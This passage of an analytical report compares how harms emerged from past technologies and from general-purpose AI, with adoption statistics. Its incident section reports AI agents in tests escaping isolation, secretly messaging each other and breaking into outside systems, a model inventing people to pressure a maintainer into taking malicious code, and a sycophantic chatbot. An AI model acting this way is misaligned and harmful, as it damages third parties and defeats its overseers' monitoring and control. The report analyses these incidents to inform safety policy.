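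In the remaining two cases, companies had evidence of harm but told the public otherwise. In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues draw lessons for AI policy from both cases.

Solid evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they publicly stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that would call for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and from 1966 cigarette packets had to say that smoking "may be hazardous". Lawsuits eventually made the companies' documents public and ended in a settlement in 1998.

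The delay before 1950 had a different cause. Factories had made cigarettes by machine since the 1880s, but smoking them became common only in the twentieth century, and lung cancer usually takes decades to develop. No trial of a reasonable length could have found the harm. Of the seven cases, this is the best example of a harm that people could recognise only after long and widespread use.

Oil companies knew about global warming early. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, their trade association, warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. The report described a 25% increase in carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic. According to research cited by Bommasani and colleagues, ExxonMobil's internal projections of warming were 63 to 83% accurate. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had told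 its task force that climate change could stop world economic growth.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, see the same tactic in the debates over acid rain and the ozone layer. They were partly answering an earlier article in which Bommasani and others called for strong evidence before governments commit to strict AI rules, but both groups read the history of tobacco in much the same way. Casper and colleagues add that evidence is biased even when nobody hides it, because researchers study what is easy to measure. A government that waits for proof may therefore neglect the harms that are hardest to prove and delay the rules that would produce better evidence.

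### Where the time went

The table puts the seven cases side by side. Some dates are matters of judgement, especially those for the first credible warning.

| Technology | Introduced | First credible warning | Evidence established | Major action | Main reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | 1999 | 1996 (inside Merck), 1999 (FDA reviewer) | 2000 (against naproxen), 2004 (against placebo) | 2002 (label), 2004 (withdrawal) | Missing measurement |
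| CFCs | 1930 | 1974 | 1985–87 | 1978 (US spray cans), 1987 (treaty) | Missing measurement |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1979 | 1973 (first US limits), 1996 (US ban) | Warnings overruled |
| Cars | 1890s | 1899 | 1920s | 1968 (seat belts in new US cars) | Known harm tolerated |
| Facebook | 2004 | 2013 (small study of users' moods) | 2022 for students, otherwise disputed | 2025 (Australian ban for under-16s) | Missing measurement |
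| Cigarettes | 1880s | 1950 | 1964 | 1966 (US warning label) | Evidence suppressed |
| Fossil fuels | 1700s | 1968 | 1995 | 1997 (Kyoto Protocol) | Evidence suppressed |

The main reason for delay was a lack of measurement in three of the seven cases, and in the other four people ignored, overruled or suppressed evidence. One could move Vioxx from the first group to the second, since Merck and the FDA both had warnings they could have followed up. Slow diffusion was not the main reason in any case, though it contributed to the delay over cigarettes and CFCs. In five of the cases, at least 12 years passed between the first credible warning and major action.

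The EEA's cases show a similar mixture. *Science for precautionary decision-making*, in the EEA's second volume, concludes that science can be insufficient, but also that people can misinterpret or ignore it. Asbestos had one harm that people neglected and another that they had not yet discovered. Governments were slow to act on a clear warning in 1898 that it was dangerous, but the EEA counts mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, as a surprise until 1959.

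These results weaken the claim that harms stay hidden until a technology has spread, but they do not show that tests before release would have been enough. A longer trial could have exposed the harm from Vioxx, chemists knew that lead was poisonous, and engineers could have crash-tested cars. But no practical test on early users would have revealed lung cancer, ozone loss or a warmer climate. The warning about lung cancer came from comparing smokers with non-smokers, and the warnings about ozone loss and warming came from calculations based on chemistry and physics.

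The internet's poor security, another of the California report's cases, shows how diffusion can turn a known weakness into a sudden harm. Researchers described the weaknesses of computer systems in the 1970s, when few machines were connected. More than ten years later, in 1988, a student's program meant to count computers copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. The weaknesses could do more harm by then because the network had grown.

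Counts like these need caution because they include only cases chosen after harm had occurred. Many of the EEA's authors had taken part in the events they described, as the EEA acknowledges, and someone who spent years warning of a danger may remember it as more obvious than it was. Technologies that alarmed people and then proved harmless rarely get a chapter. In the EEA's second volume (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner did look for such false alarms. They examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and accepted only four as false alarms. That suggests that regulators seldom act on false alarms, but it leaves out mistaken warnings that nobody acted on.

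A list of recognised harms also leaves out those that nobody has recognised yet. This omission supports the claim about diffusion, because a harm that builds up slowly across a whole society is one of the easiest to overlook. The figures on medicines do cover drugs with no recognised harm, since Downing and colleagues followed every new drug, including the 151 that had no safety event, but they can still miss harms that nobody has noticed. If Merck had not tested Vioxx as a treatment for bowel growths, the drug might have stayed on the market for years longer, and the heart attacks it caused would have looked like any others.

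## How far general-purpose AI has spread by late 2026

The slow harms in the claim can occur only where people or organisations have come to depend on AI. Published figures give opposite impressions of how common this dependence is because they measure different things: how many people use AI, how much they use it, and how far organisations have changed around it. About 62% of working-age Americans use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. But it assists only about 6% of working hours, and most firms that use AI have changed nothing about their business to do so.

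### People and their hours

Americans took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 2026) compares the three from the date of each technology's first mass-market product. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports 20% adoption for the internet after two years and for the personal computer after three.

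Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, but only slightly faster at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reports that 28% of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, while 25% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981. Most of AI's lead came from use at home, where ChatGPT ran on phones and laptops that people already owned, whereas families had to buy a computer.

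Bick, Blandin and Deming still run the survey every quarter. The share of working-age adults who use generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). This series is somewhat higher for 2024 than the first published results. Over the same period, the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33.3% to 45.2% (FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*).

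The share of working hours in which people use AI is much smaller than the share of workers who use it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers used generative AI for work in a given week by the second quarter of 2026. They used it in 6.3% of all working hours, up from 4.1% in late 2024. The time saved equaled 2.2% of all working hours. If users work as many hours as everyone else, they use AI for about 16% of their working time, or about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

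These estimates are rough. In a related survey, people chose a range such as "15 to 60 minutes" a day, which the researchers counted as 37.5 minutes. Workers may also overlook AI built into another product, such as the summaries above search results. The lower range that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted for August 2024 is now out of date. The published version of the same research gives 1% to 7% of working hours for late 2024.

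Workers also use AI for only part of what they do. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But the share of people doing a given task who use AI for it reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks.

One survey can produce several adoption rates, depending on how use is defined. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Of these, 63.5% had ever used generative AI, 51.8% had used it for work, and 37.4% had used it in the previous week. The last group reported that AI cut their working time by 3.8% on average, although about half saved hardly any time. Workers who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that most of the saved time became leisure on the job. Output figures would therefore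 not reflect much of this use.

### What the Census Bureau asks firms

The best evidence on American firms comes from the Census Bureau, which divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys each panel every 12 weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate for the winter of 2025–26 at around 10%, or about 117,000 businesses. That many responses makes chance errors small, but it can't correct for any difference between the firms that reply and those that don't.

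The Bureau's main question is whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. At first it asked only about use "in producing goods or services", and 3.7% of firms said yes in September 2023 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no, so in November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function.

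*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that reproduces the Census figures, gives 17.3% for the first survey with the new wording. The figure had risen to 24.6% by early October 2026. Only that rise shows growth, because the earlier jump from about 10% to 17.3% came from the new question.

The Bureau has since changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" from 19 October because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new question also includes the old name, and its first two results, 24.2% and 25.0%, show no obvious break from earlier results.

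Large firms use AI most. Willison averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. Use varies just as widely between industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives spring rates of 39.7% for the information sector, 33.9% for finance and insurance, and about 14% for retail.

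### Why another survey found 69%

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours. More than 90% of the executives had seen no effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% had seen no effect on sales per employee. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

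Part of the gap between this survey and the Census figures comes from how researchers count firms. A hypothetical economy has 95 small firms of 10 people each and five large firms of 400. If 19 of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, 23% of firms use it. But those firms employ 1,790 of the 2,950 workers, so 61% of workers are at a firm that uses AI. Neither figure measures how many workers use AI themselves.

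*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) finds the same effect in real surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. Among the labour force, 41% used generative AI at work, and the American part of the executive survey implied that 78% worked at firms with AI. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers.

But weighting does not explain the whole gap. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind the Gap* that the figure for American executives is still 69% without weights. Large firms are overrepresented in that sample, and the executives first answered a question about their own use of AI, which may have made them more likely to say that their firms used it. Listing particular technologies in a survey, such as speech recognition, also affects the answers because it reminds people of uses they would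 not have thought of as AI.

Yotzov and colleagues suggest that senior executives know more about their firms' use of AI than the people who answer the Census Bureau's survey. But the gap is also large in Germany, where the official survey goes to IT managers and lists similar technologies. The official survey found that 26% of firms used AI, compared with 65% in the executive survey. Allen raises the possibility that executives now feel pressure to report using AI.

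Payment records give yet another result. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in Ramp's records paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp provides corporate payment cards, and its customers may not be typical of American firms.

In early 2026, Bick and colleagues found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across six European countries, where rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Differences in how much employers encouraged AI use, and in occupation, industry and other characteristics, statistically accounted for nearly all of the gap.

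*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) reports a much lower rate from a 2024 European survey, in which 12% of workers in 35 countries used generative AI for their jobs. That survey took place well over a year earlier and included countries where under 3% of workers used it. Interviewers also met a random sample of workers in person, whereas Bick and colleagues used an online panel, whose members may be more comfortable with new software.

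| Source of the figure | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Early October 2026 | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp payment records | September 2026 | Businesses that paid for an AI product | Over 50% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey | Spring 2026 | US workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 45.2% |
| Executive survey, US part | November 2025 | US workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |
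| Official EU survey | Early 2025 | EU firms with 10 or more staff that use any of eight AI technologies | 20% |
| Henseke | 2024 | Workers in 35 European countries who use generative AI for their jobs | 12% |

None of these figures measures integration. Most of the surveys of firms would count a firm as a user if it had used a chatbot to edit a single email in the past week.

### How little most firms have changed

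The Census Bureau also asked firms that used AI what they had changed to use it. Tabarrok reports that 64% had changed nothing about the business, 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. About 18% of firms used AI at the time, so at most about 6.5% of all firms had changed anything to use it.

Most firms also report no effect on employment. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.6% said it had reduced it, and 94.6% reported no change. Two years later the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%, although the share of firms using AI had risen. These figures are based on managers' impressions, and payroll studies measure the effect more directly.

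According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or information technology. Firms that used it in more functions, or had invested more in adapting their operations, were more likely to report job losses from AI. After accounting for those two factors, how widely workers used AI for individual tasks was not significantly associated with reported job losses. These are only correlations, but they suggest that AI's effects on jobs are tied more to firms' integration of it than to individual workers' use of it.

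AI use can also spread without any decision by the firm. Workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms said the business itself used AI. Workers in some of these firms may be forming habits around a tool that management has never adopted, as when a doctor privately checks treatment plans with a chatbot.

European data show little change in jobs either. Henseke compared workers in similar occupations across countries with different rates of AI use, to separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same jobs. Henseke detected no effect on whether workers said new technology had taken away some of their tasks or given them new ones. But most interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when few workers had used AI for long.

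Developers' logs show more clearly where deep use has begun. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations on claude.ai with requests from companies that had connected Claude to their own software. In 77% of the companies' uses, the model carried out a task with little or no collaboration from a person, compared with about half on claude.ai. The share of claude.ai conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months.

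These figures date from August 2025 and cover one developer's customers. They are based on the number of uses, so a few companies with heavy traffic could account for much of the 77%. A company that sends thousands of documents through a model automatically may have changed its work far more than a hundred firms whose staff use it for emails. Appel and colleagues also found that models need the right background information for complex work, and that some firms may first have to make costly changes to how they store and share that information.

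### How long the rest might take

The Census figures allow a rough estimate of how long adoption will take. In the logistic formula, the odds of adoption grow at a constant rate, b. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026 the odds rose from 0.209 (17.3% of firms) to 0.326 (24.6%), over 0.88 years:

b = ln(0.326 ÷ 0.209) ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.50, which gives 4.39 ÷ 0.50 ≈ 9 years

On a curve that assumes every firm eventually adopts AI, the share of firms using it passed 10% in mid-2024 and would pass 90% in 2033, about nine years later.

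The estimate depends on which surveys are used. From November to early May, b was 0.32, which would mean 14 years, but from May to October it was 0.71, which would mean six. Adoption may have sped up, or some of the difference may be noise, since the reported rate once fell by 1.4 percentage points between consecutive surveys. Comparing the average of the first six surveys with the average of the last six gives a b of 0.48, which again means about nine years.

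There may also be a ceiling on adoption. If only half of all firms ever adopt AI, the same data mean that adoption is already about halfway to its limit. Dividing each share by 0.5 before calculating the odds allows for this and gives a b of 0.69. Better agents could have the opposite effect by giving firms new reasons to adopt AI. The table shows what would happen if they doubled the growth rate from October 2026.

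| Assumption | b | Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | When adoption reaches 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm eventually adopts | 0.50 | 9 years | 2033, with 90% of firms |
| Half of firms eventually adopt | 0.69 | 6 years | Early 2030, with 45% of firms |
| Every firm adopts, and agents double the growth rate | 1.0 from October 2026 | 5 years | Early 2030, with 90% of firms |

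We can't tell from a year of data which of these is right. Firms seem able to predict their own use a few months ahead. TechInformed describes a US government paper which found that over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected use to rise only from 69% of firms to 75% within three years. That would fit a ceiling well below 100%, though people who haven't yet seen a use for AI may underestimate how much they will want it later.

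By this measure, firms are adopting AI about four times as fast as factories adopted electric motors, for which b was 0.118. But that comparison overstates how fast AI is spreading, because the motor figures count the share of machine power, while the Census figures count a firm as a full adopter after a single use. The share of working hours assisted by AI is a fairer comparison. It rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about 1.75 years, which gives a b of 0.26, roughly half the rate for firms. At that rate, the share would reach 10% in 2028 and 90% in 2045, but the ceiling is probably much lower than 90% because many jobs consist largely of physical work.

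The curve for firms also doesn't predict when they will reorganise. If 90% of firms used AI in 2033 and still only 36% of those had changed anything in order to use it, about a third of all firms would have changed. Firms that have used AI for years will probably change more than those that started last month, but the Census Bureau has asked about such changes only for a short period.

### Normal or unusually fast

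In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk from November, the technology studies scholar Lee Vinsel calls the pattern of adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even". In Vinsel's account, people hear about a tool, watch early adopters use it, and try it themselves. Hype encourages them to experiment, but they keep only what they find useful, and most wait until the benefits are obvious.

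Appel and colleagues, by contrast, open their Anthropic report by citing AI's "unprecedented adoption speed". Anthropic sells AI and benefits from that impression, but the survey evidence supports it for individuals. The workplace evidence is closer to Vinsel's view, since AI adoption there was only slightly ahead of the personal computer's. Still, firms have adopted some technologies far more slowly. EIG, an American think tank, reports that only 12% of manufacturing plants used industrial robots in 2021, 60 years after the first one went into service.

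Vinsel's description of how people come to adopt a technology is compatible with almost any speed of adoption. Millions of people can learn from early adopters within months if the product is free and runs on their phones. AI can therefore spread through a normal social process and still spread much faster than earlier technologies did.

AI may also have reached a broader public early on than the internet did. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compared AI use in 16 European countries in 2025 with internet use in the same countries when it was about as common. The typical gap in use between people with high and low levels of education was 28.6 percentage points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. However, the internet arrived late in most of these countries, and the difference between the two gaps shrank to about 10 points in checks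 that adjusted for changes in the population's education levels.

With fast adoption by individuals, harms that need only a conversation or one person's habits would appear early. A wrong dose or a phishing email can do damage on the first day. Harms from long exposure take more time, but someone who began using ChatGPT in 2023 has already been exposed for more than three years. Young people are especially exposed. In 2025, 63.8% of Europeans aged 16 to 24 used generative AI, compared with 32.7% of those aged 16 to 74.

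Slow change inside firms would delay other harms, such as the hospital clerk no longer checking letters or a whole profession losing skills. The delay will vary by industry, because some industries are far ahead of the national average in using AI. By early 2026, between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it. Lenders could therefore come to share one model's mistakes while most firms in the country still do not use AI.

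If agents doubled the growth rate, firms would go from 25% to 90% adoption in a little over three years. The accounting firm in the first section took four years to lose its skills, so most other firms could adopt AI before anyone could see what had happened to the early adopters.

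## When harms from AI have appeared so far

General-purpose AI has been on the mass market for four years, long enough to sort its documented harms by how soon after release they appeared. The cases range from harm done by a model that its developer never meant to release, to harm that built up over a product's third and fourth years.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped the isolated computers they worked on and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model meant only for use inside the company. The test gave the agents 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. Of the tasks they discussed with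 each other, 93% were among those 198.

OpenAI had set up the agents to work alone, but during training in May they began leaving messages for each other in an internal software service. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access, but the people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know how much it mattered. They rebuilt the service, testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were in contact again. Over the following days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its agents.

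OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. A customer would therefore have had far more protection than Hugging Face did. OpenAI locked the model away, paused some of its training and made monitoring compulsory when models this capable use tools in tests.

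Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. Its staff ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, they left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the test's scope, across 10 runs. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5, an earlier version of the restricted model described in the first section. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

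AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models never did in 44 runs, though by the 3/n rule their true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

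This second test was not strictly pre-release. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic already offered Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work. But AISI says nobody could buy the configuration it tested.

AISI's follow-up is more worrying for testers than the incident itself. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so it would have scored well on a question-and-answer test. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

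Harm before release can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three of the four incidents. Staff found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for outside reviewers. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had a full record of the run from the first day. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

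Experts disagree about what went wrong. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to talk of AI "going rogue", because people built these agents to hack and then put them in flawed or permissive settings. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks the behaviour is hard to train away, since it has appeared in several companies' models. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the lack of monitoring. These explanations call for different remedies, but under all of them the incidents did not depend on AI having customers or on anyone changing their habits. The incidents are good evidence that AI can act dangerously before it has spread at all, but much weaker evidence of how bad early harm gets, since the most serious attempts in AISI's test failed and Hugging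 Face's known loss was small.

Outside testers also need the developer's permission. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that the UK's AISI took no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time this has happened with an Anthropic model. It is unclear whether this was related to the July incident.

### Harm within days

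On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it was too agreeable. It flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the chatbot's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

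OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released the update. Scored tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

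The user trial gave a misleading result. People tend to like being flattered, so a trial that measures whether they like the model will reward flattery. OpenAI had made the same mistake in training, where it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI first explained, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A trial ten times as large that used the same measure would probably have given the same result with more statistical confidence.

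Diffusion contributed because it had changed what people used ChatGPT for. OpenAI wrote that it was seeing more people ask for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery mostly just annoys someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it can endanger someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release checks. It is unknown how many people, if any, the flattery harmed in those few days.

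Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, caused a more visible harm around the start of 2026. X had made it easy to alter photographs with Grok, and users asked it to undress real women or put them in sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including images of men and children.

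The group's estimate rests on a sample of 20,000 images, of which 12,995 were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. In a sample that large, the 65% share would vary by chance by less than one percentage point either way. The larger uncertainty is in what the group counted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an AI tool sorted the images and that the group did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from invented figures. The group estimated that about 23,000 images appeared to show children.

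xAI limited the editing of images to paying users on 9 January and restricted the undressing of real people five days later. By then several governments had begun investigations. What xAI tested beforehand is not public, but a tester would have needed only one photograph and one request to find the problem. The harm did depend on scale, though the scale was that of X, which had built up its audience over nearly twenty years. When a company adds a feature to a service that large, there is no quiet early period in which it could notice a fault among a few users and fix it.

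### Harm over months and years

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother's lawsuit says he had used Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters, for about ten months and had become deeply attached to one of them. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' lawsuit says he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it about his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. The public learned of both cases through the lawsuits, eight months after the first death and four months after the second.

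OpenAI did test for this danger in some form. It wrote in its account of the sycophancy update that it checked models' answers to questions about suicide before release. But in August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Testers can run long conversations before release, as Anthropic now does with simulated users, so that gap came from the choice of test. However, they can't reproduce in a few weeks the effects of a teenager relying on a chatbot for most of a year.

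The Raine lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's automatic filters flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, the company's systems detected warning signs while the harm was happening, much as one of its teams received the first signs of the Hugging Face incident in May. Better monitoring would have helped only if someone had been responsible for acting on the warnings.

Neither death by itself shows how much the chatbot contributed. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a service has 800 million users at average risk, about 72,000 of them will die by suicide each year even if the chatbot has no effect, and some will have talked to it shortly before. A lawsuit can establish what a chatbot wrote to a child in crisis, which may be damning enough, but not whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of deaths.

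False citations in court filings are better documented than any other slow harm from AI, because courts record them in writing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had filed the brief three months after ChatGPT's release. The fault was already known, because OpenAI had warned at the launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible-sounding but incorrect answers.

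The programmer Simon Willison assumed that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, writing about a new database of 116 cases, he admitted that this had been naive (Willison 2025). The database, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. Later totals, from which one can work out how fast the list grew, appear in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

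| Date | Decisions in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The pace roughly doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026 and then stopped rising. The last figure is weak evidence, because Charlotin can add decisions long after the courts issue them and the period includes the summer. Still, by October the total was no longer doubling every few months, as it had in 2025.

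American lawyers alone account for 4 entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October, by Vaquill AI's count. Entries rose almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. The number of people using AI at work grew far more slowly, so adoption cannot be the whole explanation. Lawyers may have moved from trying the tools on emails to trusting them with research. Judges and opposing lawyers also learned to look for fakes, and Charlotin may have missed more of the early cases than the later ones.

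The cases come disproportionately from people with nobody to check their work. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves. A study of 114 cases involving lawyers, published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford University (Stanford CIS), found that they overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms. Across the economy, large firms use AI most. If that is also true in law, false citations are least common at the firms that use AI most, perhaps because large firms have juniors and librarians who look up every case. That would be evidence against the assumption that harm simply grows with the depth of use.

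Better tools have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal products that look up real sources before answering still gave false information 17 to 33% of the time. Researchers can measure that rate on any product before a firm buys it, but they can't measure how many lawyers will file its answers unread, and the database entries come from those filings.

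### How much of this needed diffusion

The table sorts the six cases by whether anyone had a warning and whether the harm required long or wide use.

| Case | Time from release to harm | Earlier warning | Did the harm need long or wide use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Before release | Staff saw early signs in May | No |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | During a limited release | AISI had seen nothing so severe | No |
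| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Days | Some expert testers were uneasy | No, but personal use raised the stakes |
| Grok's sexualised images | Days | Not public | Only the audience X already had |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | One to three years | Flagged messages, according to one lawsuit | Yes, months of use by one person |
| False citations | Three months for the best-known case, over two years for most | OpenAI's notice at launch | Not for one false brief, but for the burden on courts |

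Slow diffusion explains little about the first four harms. In the chatbot cases, the delay came from each user's exposure to the product, and the two boys were fairly early users of products most people had not yet tried. False citations fit the claim best because the burden on judges comes from the number of them, but testers knew of the fault from the start.

None of the six is the kind of harm illustrated by the hospital clerk or the town's ten banks, in which an organisation or a whole market changes around a model that works as well as ever. Such harms may hardly have begun, because few firms have reorganised for AI. Or they may have begun unnoticed, because they don't come before a judge or set off a security alarm. The case record fits both explanations equally well.

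### Models held back, and a harm that did not arrive

Lists of incidents leave out cases where a test worked. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. AISI also tested the model, and Basckeira reports in *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously* that the model could carry out an attack on a simulated company network by itself, and that a year earlier no model could complete even one of AISI's expert-level tasks.

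Anthropic later adopted its present split between Fable and Mythos models. The tests therefore changed who could use the technology and on what terms. Nobody can observe how much harm this prevented, because the attacks that would have followed an open release did not happen and so appear in no incident database.

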